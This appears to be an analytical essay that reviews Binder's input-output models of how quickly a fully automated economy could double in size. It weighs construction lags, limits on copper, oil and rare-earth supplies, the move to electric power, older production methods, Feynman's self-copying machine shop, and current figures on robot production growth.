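These rates are for an economy with a very different mix of output from today's. Construction makes up 19.5% of its output, compared with 4.7% in the United States now, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. The share of basic metals is 11 times as large. Today's economy would take several years to change its mix that much.

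The doubled mining costs stand for poorer ores and the expense of replacing fossil fuels. Binder assumes that equipment takes an average of one month to enter service and structures six months. Builders commit materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. A year is at the fast end of the normal range, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If structures waited an average of two years and equipment six months, growth would slow, with the 0.79 in the second row falling to 0.46.

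With all the physical requirements included, the modeled economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilization and in nine months if production never stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Robots could change tools and service machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

The slower figure is better supported, because it reflects what manufacturers say their plants could sustain. The faster figure depends on output rising in proportion to hours worked, even in construction, where the working week is now about 40 hours. Binder also assumes that machines lose value at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilization and about nine points lower with continuous operation.

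People would also want to consume some of what the machines produced. To estimate how much, Binder uses a standard formula for the growth rate that a planner would choose:

growth = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, the formula reproduces the last row of the table to within rounding. At emergency utilization, growth falls to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles in 2.2 years, and people consume a little under half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. With continuous operation, growth is 0.57 per year and the economy doubles in 1.2 years.

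Economists' estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. With ρ still at 0.1, raising η from 1 to 2 lengthens the doubling time at emergency utilization from 17 months to nearly three years. How much people choose to consume therefore matters about as much as any of the physical costs in the table. Binder's August example is a little faster. In it, the economy reinvests half its output, and both the economy and the flow of goods to consumers would double every 20 months.

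Binder expects competition to push reinvestment higher than the formula suggests. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output of the second after two years.

### The same calculation for other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to check that the result is not specific to the United States. The data covers only 45 industries per country. Growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54 and a typical doubling time of 1.3 years. The average excludes Ireland, where multinationals book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data looks faulty.

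The United States also comes out at 0.54 in this version, compared with 0.61 in the detailed one. Binder attributes the difference to the broad categories, which average fast-reproducing industries with slow ones. He thinks finer data would bring most of the other countries closer to 0.6.

The countries' growth rates are similar, so an American accounting quirk is unlikely to explain the fast growth. But Germany has the slowest rate, which is odd given its famous machine-tool industry. Statistical offices value old capital differently, so some of the spread may come from accounting rather than technology. The list also omits China, Taiwan and South Korea, which make a large share of the world's electronics.

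### Copper, iron and magnets

The mining row in the table combines metal ores with oil and gas, although their effects on growth are very different. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. The same increase for oil and gas would reduce it to 0.23. The results for metals, but not for fuel, support Binder's argument in August that mining is too small a part of output for even large cost increases to slow growth much.

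Copper is the common metal most likely to constrain growth. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder assumes that mining costs are inversely proportional to grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock to be dug and crushed. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tonnes. The grade would fall to 0.37%, and the equipment needed per tonne would rise 1.4-fold. For an economy five times today's size, the grade would be 0.25%, and the equipment needed per tonne would be twice today's.

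Binder also gives a figure for a tenfold economy, a 3.3-fold increase at a grade of 0.15%, but warns that the trend probably breaks down there. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A tenfold economy with today's designs would also need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, more than the 5 or 6 billion tonnes estimated to remain, including undiscovered deposits. On those estimates, copper would run out when the economy was seven to nine times its present size.

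Before then, manufacturers would have to switch from copper to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger. The switch looks manageable, but smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so some of the constraint would shift from mining to electricity generation.

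Iron matters more than copper because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, but iron is far less of a problem. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst in use, so even at ten times today's output, mines would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. Known reserves would last 76 years at the present mining rate. If mining doubled every year, they would last a little under six years, but by then the economy would be about 50 times its present size.

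Robots also need strong magnets for their motors, and those that work at high temperatures contain dysprosium, a rare-earth element. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so mines would have to dig up and process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, producing each tonne would take seven times as much equipment. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that used them would be bulkier or weaker.

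Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP, which is correct for copper and oil, though not for iron. But an economy that doubled every year would take about five years to grow 30-fold, and the early doublings could happen without a substitute for copper.

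### Growth without oil

Oil would run short much sooner than any metal. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital.

Binder gives two different limits on how far oil could support growth. In the main text, oil is nearly exhausted by the time the economy has grown fourfold, while in the appendix it can barely support a doubling. The first figure seems to count only the oil used in construction, since 1,500 billion barrels is enough to build today's capital three more times. But vehicles and chemical plants would keep using oil during the expansion, and Binder puts the full requirement at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each addition the size of today's economy. On that basis, oil would run out when the economy was between 2.5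 and three times its present size. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that size in less than two years.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer. Factories can turn either into liquid fuel. Climate damage would limit the burning of both long before supplies ran out.

Binder therefore models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He removes all fossil fuels and replaces every three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Electricity demand rises 1.42-fold. At emergency utilization, and before any lags, the growth rates are:

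| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels with fivefold oil and gas costs | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

These results make the 1.2-year doubling time look optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. That figure accounts for the energy transition only by doubling mining and fuel costs, which leaves growth at 0.70 per year before lags. The electric economies reach only 0.45 to 0.50 with 2030 costs. If lags slowed them in the same way, growth would be about 0.40 with solar and 0.44 with nuclear, a doubling in 19 to 21 months even with no consumption. Binder's August estimate is similar, with doubling times "closer to two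 years than one" for an economy that doesn't burn fossil fuels.

Even this may be too fast. Four hours of batteries cannot keep a factory running through the night, and emergency utilization depends on night shifts. The three-to-one saving is realistic for vehicles but too generous for furnaces, because replacing a gas furnace with an electric one saves much less energy than replacing an engine with an electric motor. Heavy industry, which uses a lot of heat, dominates the fast-growing economy. But the calculation uses conventional panels and power stations, and cheaper designs would raise the growth rate.

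### Dollars instead of tonnes

The model describes physical goods using data in dollars, but prices don't affect the growth rate as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same product. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, each dollar of machines would use $1 of steel instead of 50 cents, but each dollar of steel would need only $1 of machines instead of $2. These changes cancel out, so the growth rate would still be 0.4.

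In practice, large customers get discounts, and a single industry sells products as different as forklifts and precision lathes. *Physical and Monetary Input-Output Analysis*, part of a long debate among economists, traces the differences between physical and dollar models to their assumptions about prices. In 1966, Hamburger and colleagues also wanted to use physical units but doubted that anyone would ever collect such data for thousands of goods.

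Input-output tables measured in dollars have sometimes predicted physical needs well. According to Binder, Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented input-output tables, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of per cent. But the American economy of 1950 was broadly similar to that of 1945. A projection for an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share depends much more on which machines the average dollar of "machinery" represents.

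The capital data is a bigger weakness. It covers only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its group. A chip plant, one of the most expensive kinds of factory in the world, gets the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the computer and electronics industry. The figures also count machines at their depreciated value. An old press valued at a third of its original price may still produce as much as a new one bought at full price. If so, the data understates how much capital new factories would need.

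Errors in the capital figures matter far more here than in ordinary forecasts. Kogelschatz cites a formula for how errors in the tables affect the growth rate. It implies that the effect of an error in current inputs, relative to an equal error in capital, is one divided by the growth rate. That ratio is about 30 in an economy growing at 3% a year, but only about 1.3 at a growth rate of 0.79. If industry needed a quarter more capital than Binder assumes, growth at emergency utilization would drop from 0.79 to a little over 0.6. This would add about three months to the doubling time, a significant delay, but growth would still be far faster than today's.

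### Production methods from 2017

Binder considers the estimate conservative because it keeps production methods that companies designed around human workers and their wages. For instance, the data-centre industry in the model still buys advertising because data-processing companies did so in 2017. Letting the methods change would speed up growth considerably, and larger production runs would probably reduce costs further.

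Fixed methods also hide some difficulties. The United States imports many of its chips and machine tools, but the model has no foreign trade, so it assumes that American plants make those goods with American amounts of capital. It also assumes that doubling the number of plants always doubles output. This is reasonable for machine shops but less certain for products that depend on a few specialised suppliers, because a new supplier would have to learn what the existing ones spent decades working out.

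These problems are likely to be worst at the start, while redesigned factories would bring larger gains later. Binder is therefore probably right that assuming 2017 methods understates how fast a mature robot economy could grow, but the same assumption may overstate how fast the first generation of robot factories could double.

### What if some tasks still need people?

The model's most important assumption is full automation, which here mainly means automation of manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely accepts this distinction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, which may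 be right but is a claim about technology, not economics.

Binder's reply on partial automation is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. In general, output can grow by a factor of one divided by the share of work that still needs people, so each halving of that share allows one more doubling. A share of a fifth allows a little over two doublings, a twentieth just over four, and a hundredth between six and seven.

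A shortage of workers is therefore unlikely to be the problem at first, particularly since recruits could come from shops and offices as well as factories. A shortage of skills could be, because even a small share of the work could hold up growth if it needed long training and nothing could replace it. Almost anyone could learn to pack boxes in a week, but if the remaining twentieth of the work is aligning the optics in chip-making equipment, a million former office workers would be little help for years, and by then a fast-growing economy should have doubled several times.

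Binder adds that by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks. The theoretical paper *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In its model, capital and labour may complement each other at any fixed level of automation, so a shortage of workers can slow production. But as data and capital accumulate, machines can take over more tasks, until human labour hardly matters. Accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both can produce runaway growth.

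This supports Binder if machines can learn the remaining tasks from more data, as may be true of sorting parts or welding in awkward positions, but less so if those tasks are rare repairs that produce little data. In either case, limited supplies of copper and oil would force changes in production methods before a 20-fold expansion used up the supply of workers.

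## Binder's case for doubling in four to eight months

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months, if its production methods could change. The estimate is in the third part of his series and uses the same American tables that gave a doubling time of about a year in the first part. It assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. Every other method is one that American industry has used at some point since 1947.

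Companies chose their current methods to suit current prices. Labour is expensive, so they buy machines that save it. Workers have to be on site, so they build offices, locker rooms and car parks. Interest rates are low, so it makes sense to buy equipment that lasts for decades. In an automated economy, labour would become very cheap, and capital would be so productive that tying it up for years would cost a great deal. The best way to make steel or cement would therefore change.

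### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

Binder first re-estimated construction lags, because they matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy has one kind of capital, K, which never wears out. Each unit produces k units of new capital a year, and the owners reinvest everything. If new capital takes L years to start working, the capital entering service today comes from the smaller stock that existed L years ago:

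dK/dt = k·K(t − L)

If K grows as e^(gt), the left side is g·e^(gt) and the right side is k·e^(gt)·e^(−gL). Dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

g = k·e^(−gL)

The factor e^(−gL) is the economy's size L years ago as a fraction of its size now. At 3% growth, the economy was nearly as big a year ago as it is today, so a one-year delay hardly matters. An economy that doubles every few months was far smaller a year ago and could pay for proportionally less.

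| Growth rate without delay (k) | Doubling time, no delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 10.2 months | 14.7 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 5.9 months | 9.8 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 3.7 months | 6.9 months |

A one-year delay adds about 40% to the doubling time in the top row and more than triples it in the bottom row. Better machines also help less when delays are long. A 1% rise in k raises g by only 1/(1 + gL) per cent, which is 0.5% at a growth rate of 1 with a one-year delay.

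In the full model, each industry has its own delays. Binder's central case removes all the time for permits and paperwork, and shortens construction to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated, with robot crews working around the clock. Some delays remain, because concrete has to set and a new chip plant needs time to raise its yield. Binder also ignores order queues. Customers wait years for a large power transformer, but he counts only the roughly three months it takes to make one. That is fair only if the economy already has enough transformer plants.

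These compressed delays reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, a doubling time of about 12 months. In the formula above, a single delay of just under three months would have the same effect. Everything that follows uses 0.68 as the baseline. Unlike Binder's earlier figure of 0.59, it excludes the doubled mining and fuel costs.

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips need only a small fraction of the economy's capital, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding production.

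Under the lag formula, capital that waits L years before producing anything is in effect e^(gL) times as expensive. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital goods at today's interest rates. The same wait would multiply the cost by 3.9 at a growth rate of 0.68, and by 40 at 1.84, the highest rate Binder reaches with compressed delays. His reply therefore works for an economy that doubles once a year, but if the economy doubled every four or five months, even a small industry with two-year delays could absorb a large share of all investment.

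### Offices, payrolls and driver's cabs

Binder's original model already excluded consumer goods, but it still counted things firms buy for their workers, such as a mining company's lunches for its miners. For the new estimate, he went through the tables row by row and asked what a firm without people would still need. He removed offices and shops entirely but kept warehouses. He cut the cost of factory buildings by 10% to exclude bathrooms, locker rooms and parking, and the cost of vehicles by 10% to exclude cabs and dashboards. He kept part of the spending on lawyers and accountants, because an AI-run firm would have no payroll but would still audit its books.

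Savings raise the growth rate by roughly the value of goods saved each year divided by the value of the capital stock. In an economy with $100 of capital, if firms stop paying $5 a year in office rent, they can spend that $5 on new machines, which adds about 0.05 to the growth rate. If they instead do without $5 worth of offices they own, they save only the yearly cost of replacing and adding to those offices, which adds about 0.035. Offices are the largest saving of both kinds, followed by management and administrative services.

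This change alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. Binder is rightly more confident in it than in any of his other changes. The 10% cut and the split of legal work are guesses, but most of the saving comes from buildings that would plainly stand empty.

### Better-run plants

In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. AI could manage every plant as well as the best ones, but Bloom and colleagues (2019) attributed only about a third of the spread in productivity between plants to management, research, computing and workers' education. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors. Binder assumes AI would close only that third of the gap, which would make the average manufacturing plant about 12% more productive.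 He assumes a 10% gain for other industries.

Binder then assumes that half of the gain saves labour and half saves all inputs equally. Saving labour barely affects growth once labour is cheap, so the rise in growth comes mostly from the other half, which cuts the materials and machines needed for each unit of output by about 6%. He describes this rise as modest.

Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate depends on a much larger gain from management, a factor of two to four. Binder's figures cover only the gap between existing plants, so an AI might do better than the best of them. But the figures suggest that copying good practice would deliver only a small part of the gain Davidson and Hadshar assumed.

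### Machines built to wear out

Suppose a manufacturer can buy a press that costs $100 and lasts 20 years, or a flimsier one that costs $60 and lasts five. At 5% interest, the sturdy press costs about $10 a year, half of it interest and half wear, and the flimsy one costs $15. If the manufacturer could earn 80% a year by investing the money elsewhere, the sturdy press would cost $85 a year and the flimsy one only $60.

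An economy that doubles every year would therefore use cheaper equipment and replace it more often. It would grow more than a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would do nearly all of its work after becoming a negligible part of the capital stock. Binder also discussed the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in a July 2026 interview with Forethought.

It is much less clear how far designers could take this. A foundation has to bear its load and a power line has to carry its current, even if the owner plans to scrap them soon. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess which components could have a cheaper design and to set a limit for each type of equipment. No measurements support these limits, and he calls the individual figures ballpark estimates.

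Applying only the limits to the baseline raises growth from 0.68 to slightly under 0.85, and about half the gain comes from buildings. Binder is unsure whether industry could reach these limits. He considers a uniform 10% saving on all capital conservative, and I trust that estimate more than the itemised limits.

### More robots per machine

Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the worker's present wage. At that price, a factory might have robots load a press by hand instead of buying an automatic feeder, and so use more labour and fewer specialised machines. How far factories would shift this way depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is zero, they use the two in fixed proportions, so cheaper labour doesn't change the mix. If it is one, labour and capital each keep the same share of costs even when their prices change.

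Studies of manufacturing plants put the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery below one. If it were 0.5, for example, and the relative price of labour fell to 8% of its original level, labour per machine would rise 3.5-fold, the square root of 1/0.08. In Binder's central case, half of all industries more than halve the machinery they use per unit of output.

Binder warns against taking the results too seriously, because the studies measured how plants respond to small changes in wages, not to a collapse in wages. The extra robots and computers also have to be built and installed, and the longer delays offset some of the gain.

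With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with Claude's limits on cheaper equipment. Removing offices and staff services accounts for only 0.20 of the rise from 0.68 to 1.28. The other 0.40 comes from the three changes Binder is less certain about.

### The methods of 1947

The historical trend is evidence against the idea that industry could manage with less machinery. Binder uses US input-output tables, which go back to 1947, to calculate how fast each year's economy could have grown with free labour. He finds that the rate has more than halved over seven decades. Manufacturers mostly raised output per worker by giving each worker more and better machines, so capital per unit of output also rose.

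That was sensible while wages were rising. But if labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

The economy of 1947 made no robots or AI chips, so Binder combines it with later ones. He pictures the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each using the methods of its time. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers and ships them to the others. The islands also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each provides its own construction and business services. A computer program then finds the combination of methods that gives the fastest growth. A smelter on the 1972 island has to use 1972 buildings and law firms, so the program cannot pick only the best features of each period.

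Only 97 of the 398 industries make products that Binder considers comparable across the years. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. If the islands trade only goods compared this way, and firms drop their offices and staff services, growth reaches 1.12 a year with compressed delays. Less reliable comparisons use physical units for products that have changed somewhat, or sales adjusted for inflation. Growth rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 when these are included along with better management and cheaper equipment. Binder leaves out the calculated shift from machines to labour because the older methods already include it.

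The program takes its methods for making most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables, and for most machinery from the 1987 tables. Binder also tried tables for 1967, 1977 and 1997, but the program made almost no use of them. Adding present-day methods from other rich countries made little difference either. In reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that China might grow somewhat faster than the United States because it uses more labour, but he could find no reliable data.

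The falling growth rate is good evidence that industry once operated with less capital. The 1.84 figure is weaker evidence. A program that picks the best of five imperfect estimates for each product will tend to pick ones that are too favourable, such as those for a 1947 industry whose capital is understated in the records. The oldest capital data are also partly reconstructed, using the 1963 mix of buildings and equipment for 1947. And some of the machinery that mills have added since 1947 controls pollution, so people might still want it.

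### How firm the range is

The table gives Binder's main results, assuming compressed delays and plants running at emergency utilization. The last column applies his earlier formula for how much people would choose to consume, with the same settings.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time with consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months | 22 months |
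| Without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 16 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months | 9.5 to 11 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without offices and staff services | 1.12 | 7.4 months | 12 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with three of the changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months | 7 to 8 months |

The lower end of Binder's range, a rate of 1, has reasonable support. His most reliable historical comparisons, combined with his most reliable change to modern methods, give a rate above 1. A rate of 2 is higher than any in the table and would probably require plants to run for more hours than manufacturers say they could sustain in an emergency.

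Fast construction matters most at the top of the range. If the average delay were a year instead of just under three months, the one-good formula would give about 0.49 instead of 0.68 for the baseline, and about 1.0 instead of 1.84 at the top of the range. A one-year average delay corresponds to projects that take around two years to build, which is common for large plants now.

Fuel is another weakness. Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods, though he doubts they would change the broad result. In his first model, switching to solar or nuclear power cut growth from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50. If the switch reduced growth by the same proportion here, the range of 1 to 2 would fall to roughly 0.6 to 1.3, a doubling every six to 14 months even if people consumed nothing. Cheaper, shorter-lived power plants might offset some of that loss.

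### Could smaller machines double in five weeks?

Carl Feynman, an engineer, commented under Binder's post that his own, cruder analysis had given a doubling time of about five weeks. The largest gain came from making everything smaller. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but the part is a fifth as long, the cut takes a fifth of the time.

Feynman had described the idea in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a 2024 post about an automated machine shop that fits in a cubic metre and weighs 50 kilograms. He estimated that one machinist would need about a year to make all the equipment in an ordinary machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Shrinking the shop to a fifth of its normal size divides the time by five, and working without rest divides it by four. Feynman then doubles the result because the robot arms would be clumsier than a person:

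1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

Small machines would mostly make small goods, but Feynman doesn't see this as a problem because the tiny shops could multiply first and later build larger shops to make full-sized products. At one doubling every five weeks, a single shop would become about a thousand within a year.

The calculation covers machining and assembly but not the industries that supply them. Each new shop starts from a 60-kilogram delivery of steel castings, electronics and other parts. Steel makes up 92% of the material and lubricants another 6%. The remaining 2% includes the electronics, which several readers thought posed most of the difficulty, since a machine shop can't make chips. Feynman's shop therefore depends on a large economy that doubles far more slowly.

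Some of those industries also get no benefit from being small. Feynman lists ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions to his rule. Steelmaking is a more serious exception, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. He guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for about 100 of his shops. The shops could still multiply, because one mill could supply 15,000 of them, but the mill would have to be full-sized and would take correspondingly long to build.

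Readers also doubted that the shop could work with so few materials. Feynman would replace carbide cutting tools with hardened steel and most plastics with metal. One reader objected that this would make the shop less efficient, since manufacturers use carbide and plastic because they are cheaper overall. Feynman accepted some loss of efficiency in return for faster copying. He had a better answer to the worry that each generation would be less precise than the last. Between 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones.

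Delays would be harder to overcome. Doubling in five weeks means a growth rate of about 7 a year. If parts and materials took an average of three months to arrive and start working, the lag formula implies that the growth rate without any delay would have to be 39 a year, so machines would have to produce their own value in a little over nine days. Small machines could speed up machining a great deal, but the whole economy would keep pace only if steel, chips and power plants arrived almost as quickly.

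### Better technology and the energy limit on speed

Binder planned a fourth part of the series, on how far better technology could speed up production, but it does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026 the author page for his forum account, djbinder, listed only the first three parts, and his August article does not mention another. He had told a reader that Part 4 discusses electricity generation in more detail, so he had probably written at least some of it.

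His July interview with Forethought did go beyond existing technology. It covered thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth, and what can be learned about them from the fastest-replicating organisms. These limits affect how quickly an economy can double rather than its eventual size.

Energy sets one such limit, because the economy can only build machines as fast as its power supply allows. The growth rate cannot exceed the energy supplied in a year divided by the energy needed to build the whole capital stock. Fast copying can take a lot of energy. Feynman's shop draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so it would use about 2,500 kilowatt-hours to make one copy of itself, or 50 per kilogram, compared with about 15 to smelt a kilogram of aluminium.

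The eight-month limit that one of Davidson and Hadshar's readers proposed for solar panels follows from the same reasoning and matches only the slow end of Binder's range. To double every four months, an economy would need to be able to rebuild all its power plants, factories and machines using no more than six months of its energy supply.

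## How long today's economy would take to reach such growth

Doubling times of a year or less apply to an economy that already consists mainly of construction, machinery, metals and power. Today's economy produces mostly consumer goods and services and very few robots, so it would first have to change what it makes. Two 2026 studies bear on how long that would take. In the second part of his series, Binder models the American economy from the day AI can do every job. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how quickly the world's robot makers could raise output with people still running the factories.

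### A machine economy that starts from nothing

Binder begins with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital K grows according to

dK/dt = gK + fY

where g is the sector's own growth rate, Y is the rest of the economy's yearly output and f is the share that investors divert. Starting from zero, the capital after t years is

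K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose investors divert 5% of a $20 trillion economy, or $1 trillion a year, and g is 0.6. Total output doubles once the automated sector produces as much as everything else, which requires about $34 trillion of capital. Setting K to 34 trillion gives e^(0.6t) = 21.4, so t is 5.1 years. The sector has $1.4 trillion of capital after one year, $8.4 trillion after three and $32 trillion after five. Investors have supplied about $5 trillion of the five-year total, and the machines have built the rest. After the first doubling, total output would double again in less than two years.

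The same formula gives the number of years to the first doubling for other values:

| Share of output diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 13 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 12 | 7.4 |

Binder takes 13% as a rough upper limit because that is the share of American GDP that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Cutting investment fiftyfold, from 5% of GDP to 0.1%, only a little more than doubles the wait. Low investment would therefore delay the first doubling by years rather than generations, provided that the automated sector can grow at 0.6 a year.

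The weakness of this model is its assumption that money can always be turned into machines. A trillion dollars can buy robot factories only if enough robots and machine tools are for sale, and machinery makes up only about 1% of American output.

### Seventy-one industries

Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries, because solving it for all 398 would take too long. A planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's plant to use and which industries to expand. No industry can produce more than its installed plant allows. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels, so any additional machinery has to come from American factories.

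A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 15 years should first expand the industries that grow fastest together, and switch to shoes near the end. The early plan would be much the same whatever the planner ultimately wanted to produce. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip takes the motorway even when neither end of the trip is on it.

Machinery and metals double within months, because America now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Before any construction lags, it grows as follows:

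| Years until utilities output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's utilization | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the mix of industries is still improving. By the third doubling, growth is close to the long-run rate from Binder's first model.

These times require freezing consumption and raising the share of output that goes into investment above 60% by the second year and to nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder concedes this would be unacceptable in any real economy. He therefore also caps the share the planner may invest, and adds an average delay between spending on new capital and using it. All the results below assume emergency utilization. Each cell gives the years until utilities output reaches twice and then four times today's level.

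| Most the planner may invest | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

In his August article, Binder writes that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, which matches the middle of the table. But all private investment in the United States is now only about 18% of GDP. Even if it rose to 30%, the first doubling would take 5.3 years with a six-month delay, and the second another 3.2. The table also leaves out the case where plants keep today's operating hours, which would add about two years even without delays. The model also assumes that the planner never builds the wrong factory. Binder's own results fit a first doubling in four to seven years better than one in four.

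However, the transition could be faster than the model suggests, because the model starts from an economy that has done nothing to prepare. Companies will probably have moved a good deal of investment into chips, robots and power before AI can do every job. Binder mentions this but does not estimate its effect, because nobody knows how fast AI will spread before then.

He tested whether the planner could save time by demolishing shops, offices and other buildings that a machine economy doesn't need. Demolition saved a few months at most. America has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and a house contains little that would help build a steelworks.

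Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers early in the boom, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing. Binder regards slow adoption of AGI as a delay that leaves the later growth rate unchanged, so anyone who thinks firms will take decades to adopt it can add those decades before the model's first year.

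### How fast robot production grows now

Denain and Rivière start from existing factories instead. They set aside robots that build robots, and AI that manages the expansion, so their figures describe the period before the feedback loop takes hold. Across all types, they find that robot production has been doubling about every three years, with very large differences between types:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
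|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Newer counts of robotic arms are slightly higher. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 59% of them. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. At that pace, yearly installations there would take seven to 14 years to double, so the mature part of the industry is not yet growing explosively.

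Shipments of humanoid robots are growing far faster. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Denain and Rivière count 16,000 for the whole of 2025. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for 2026, which would mean that annual shipments were doubling about every seven months.

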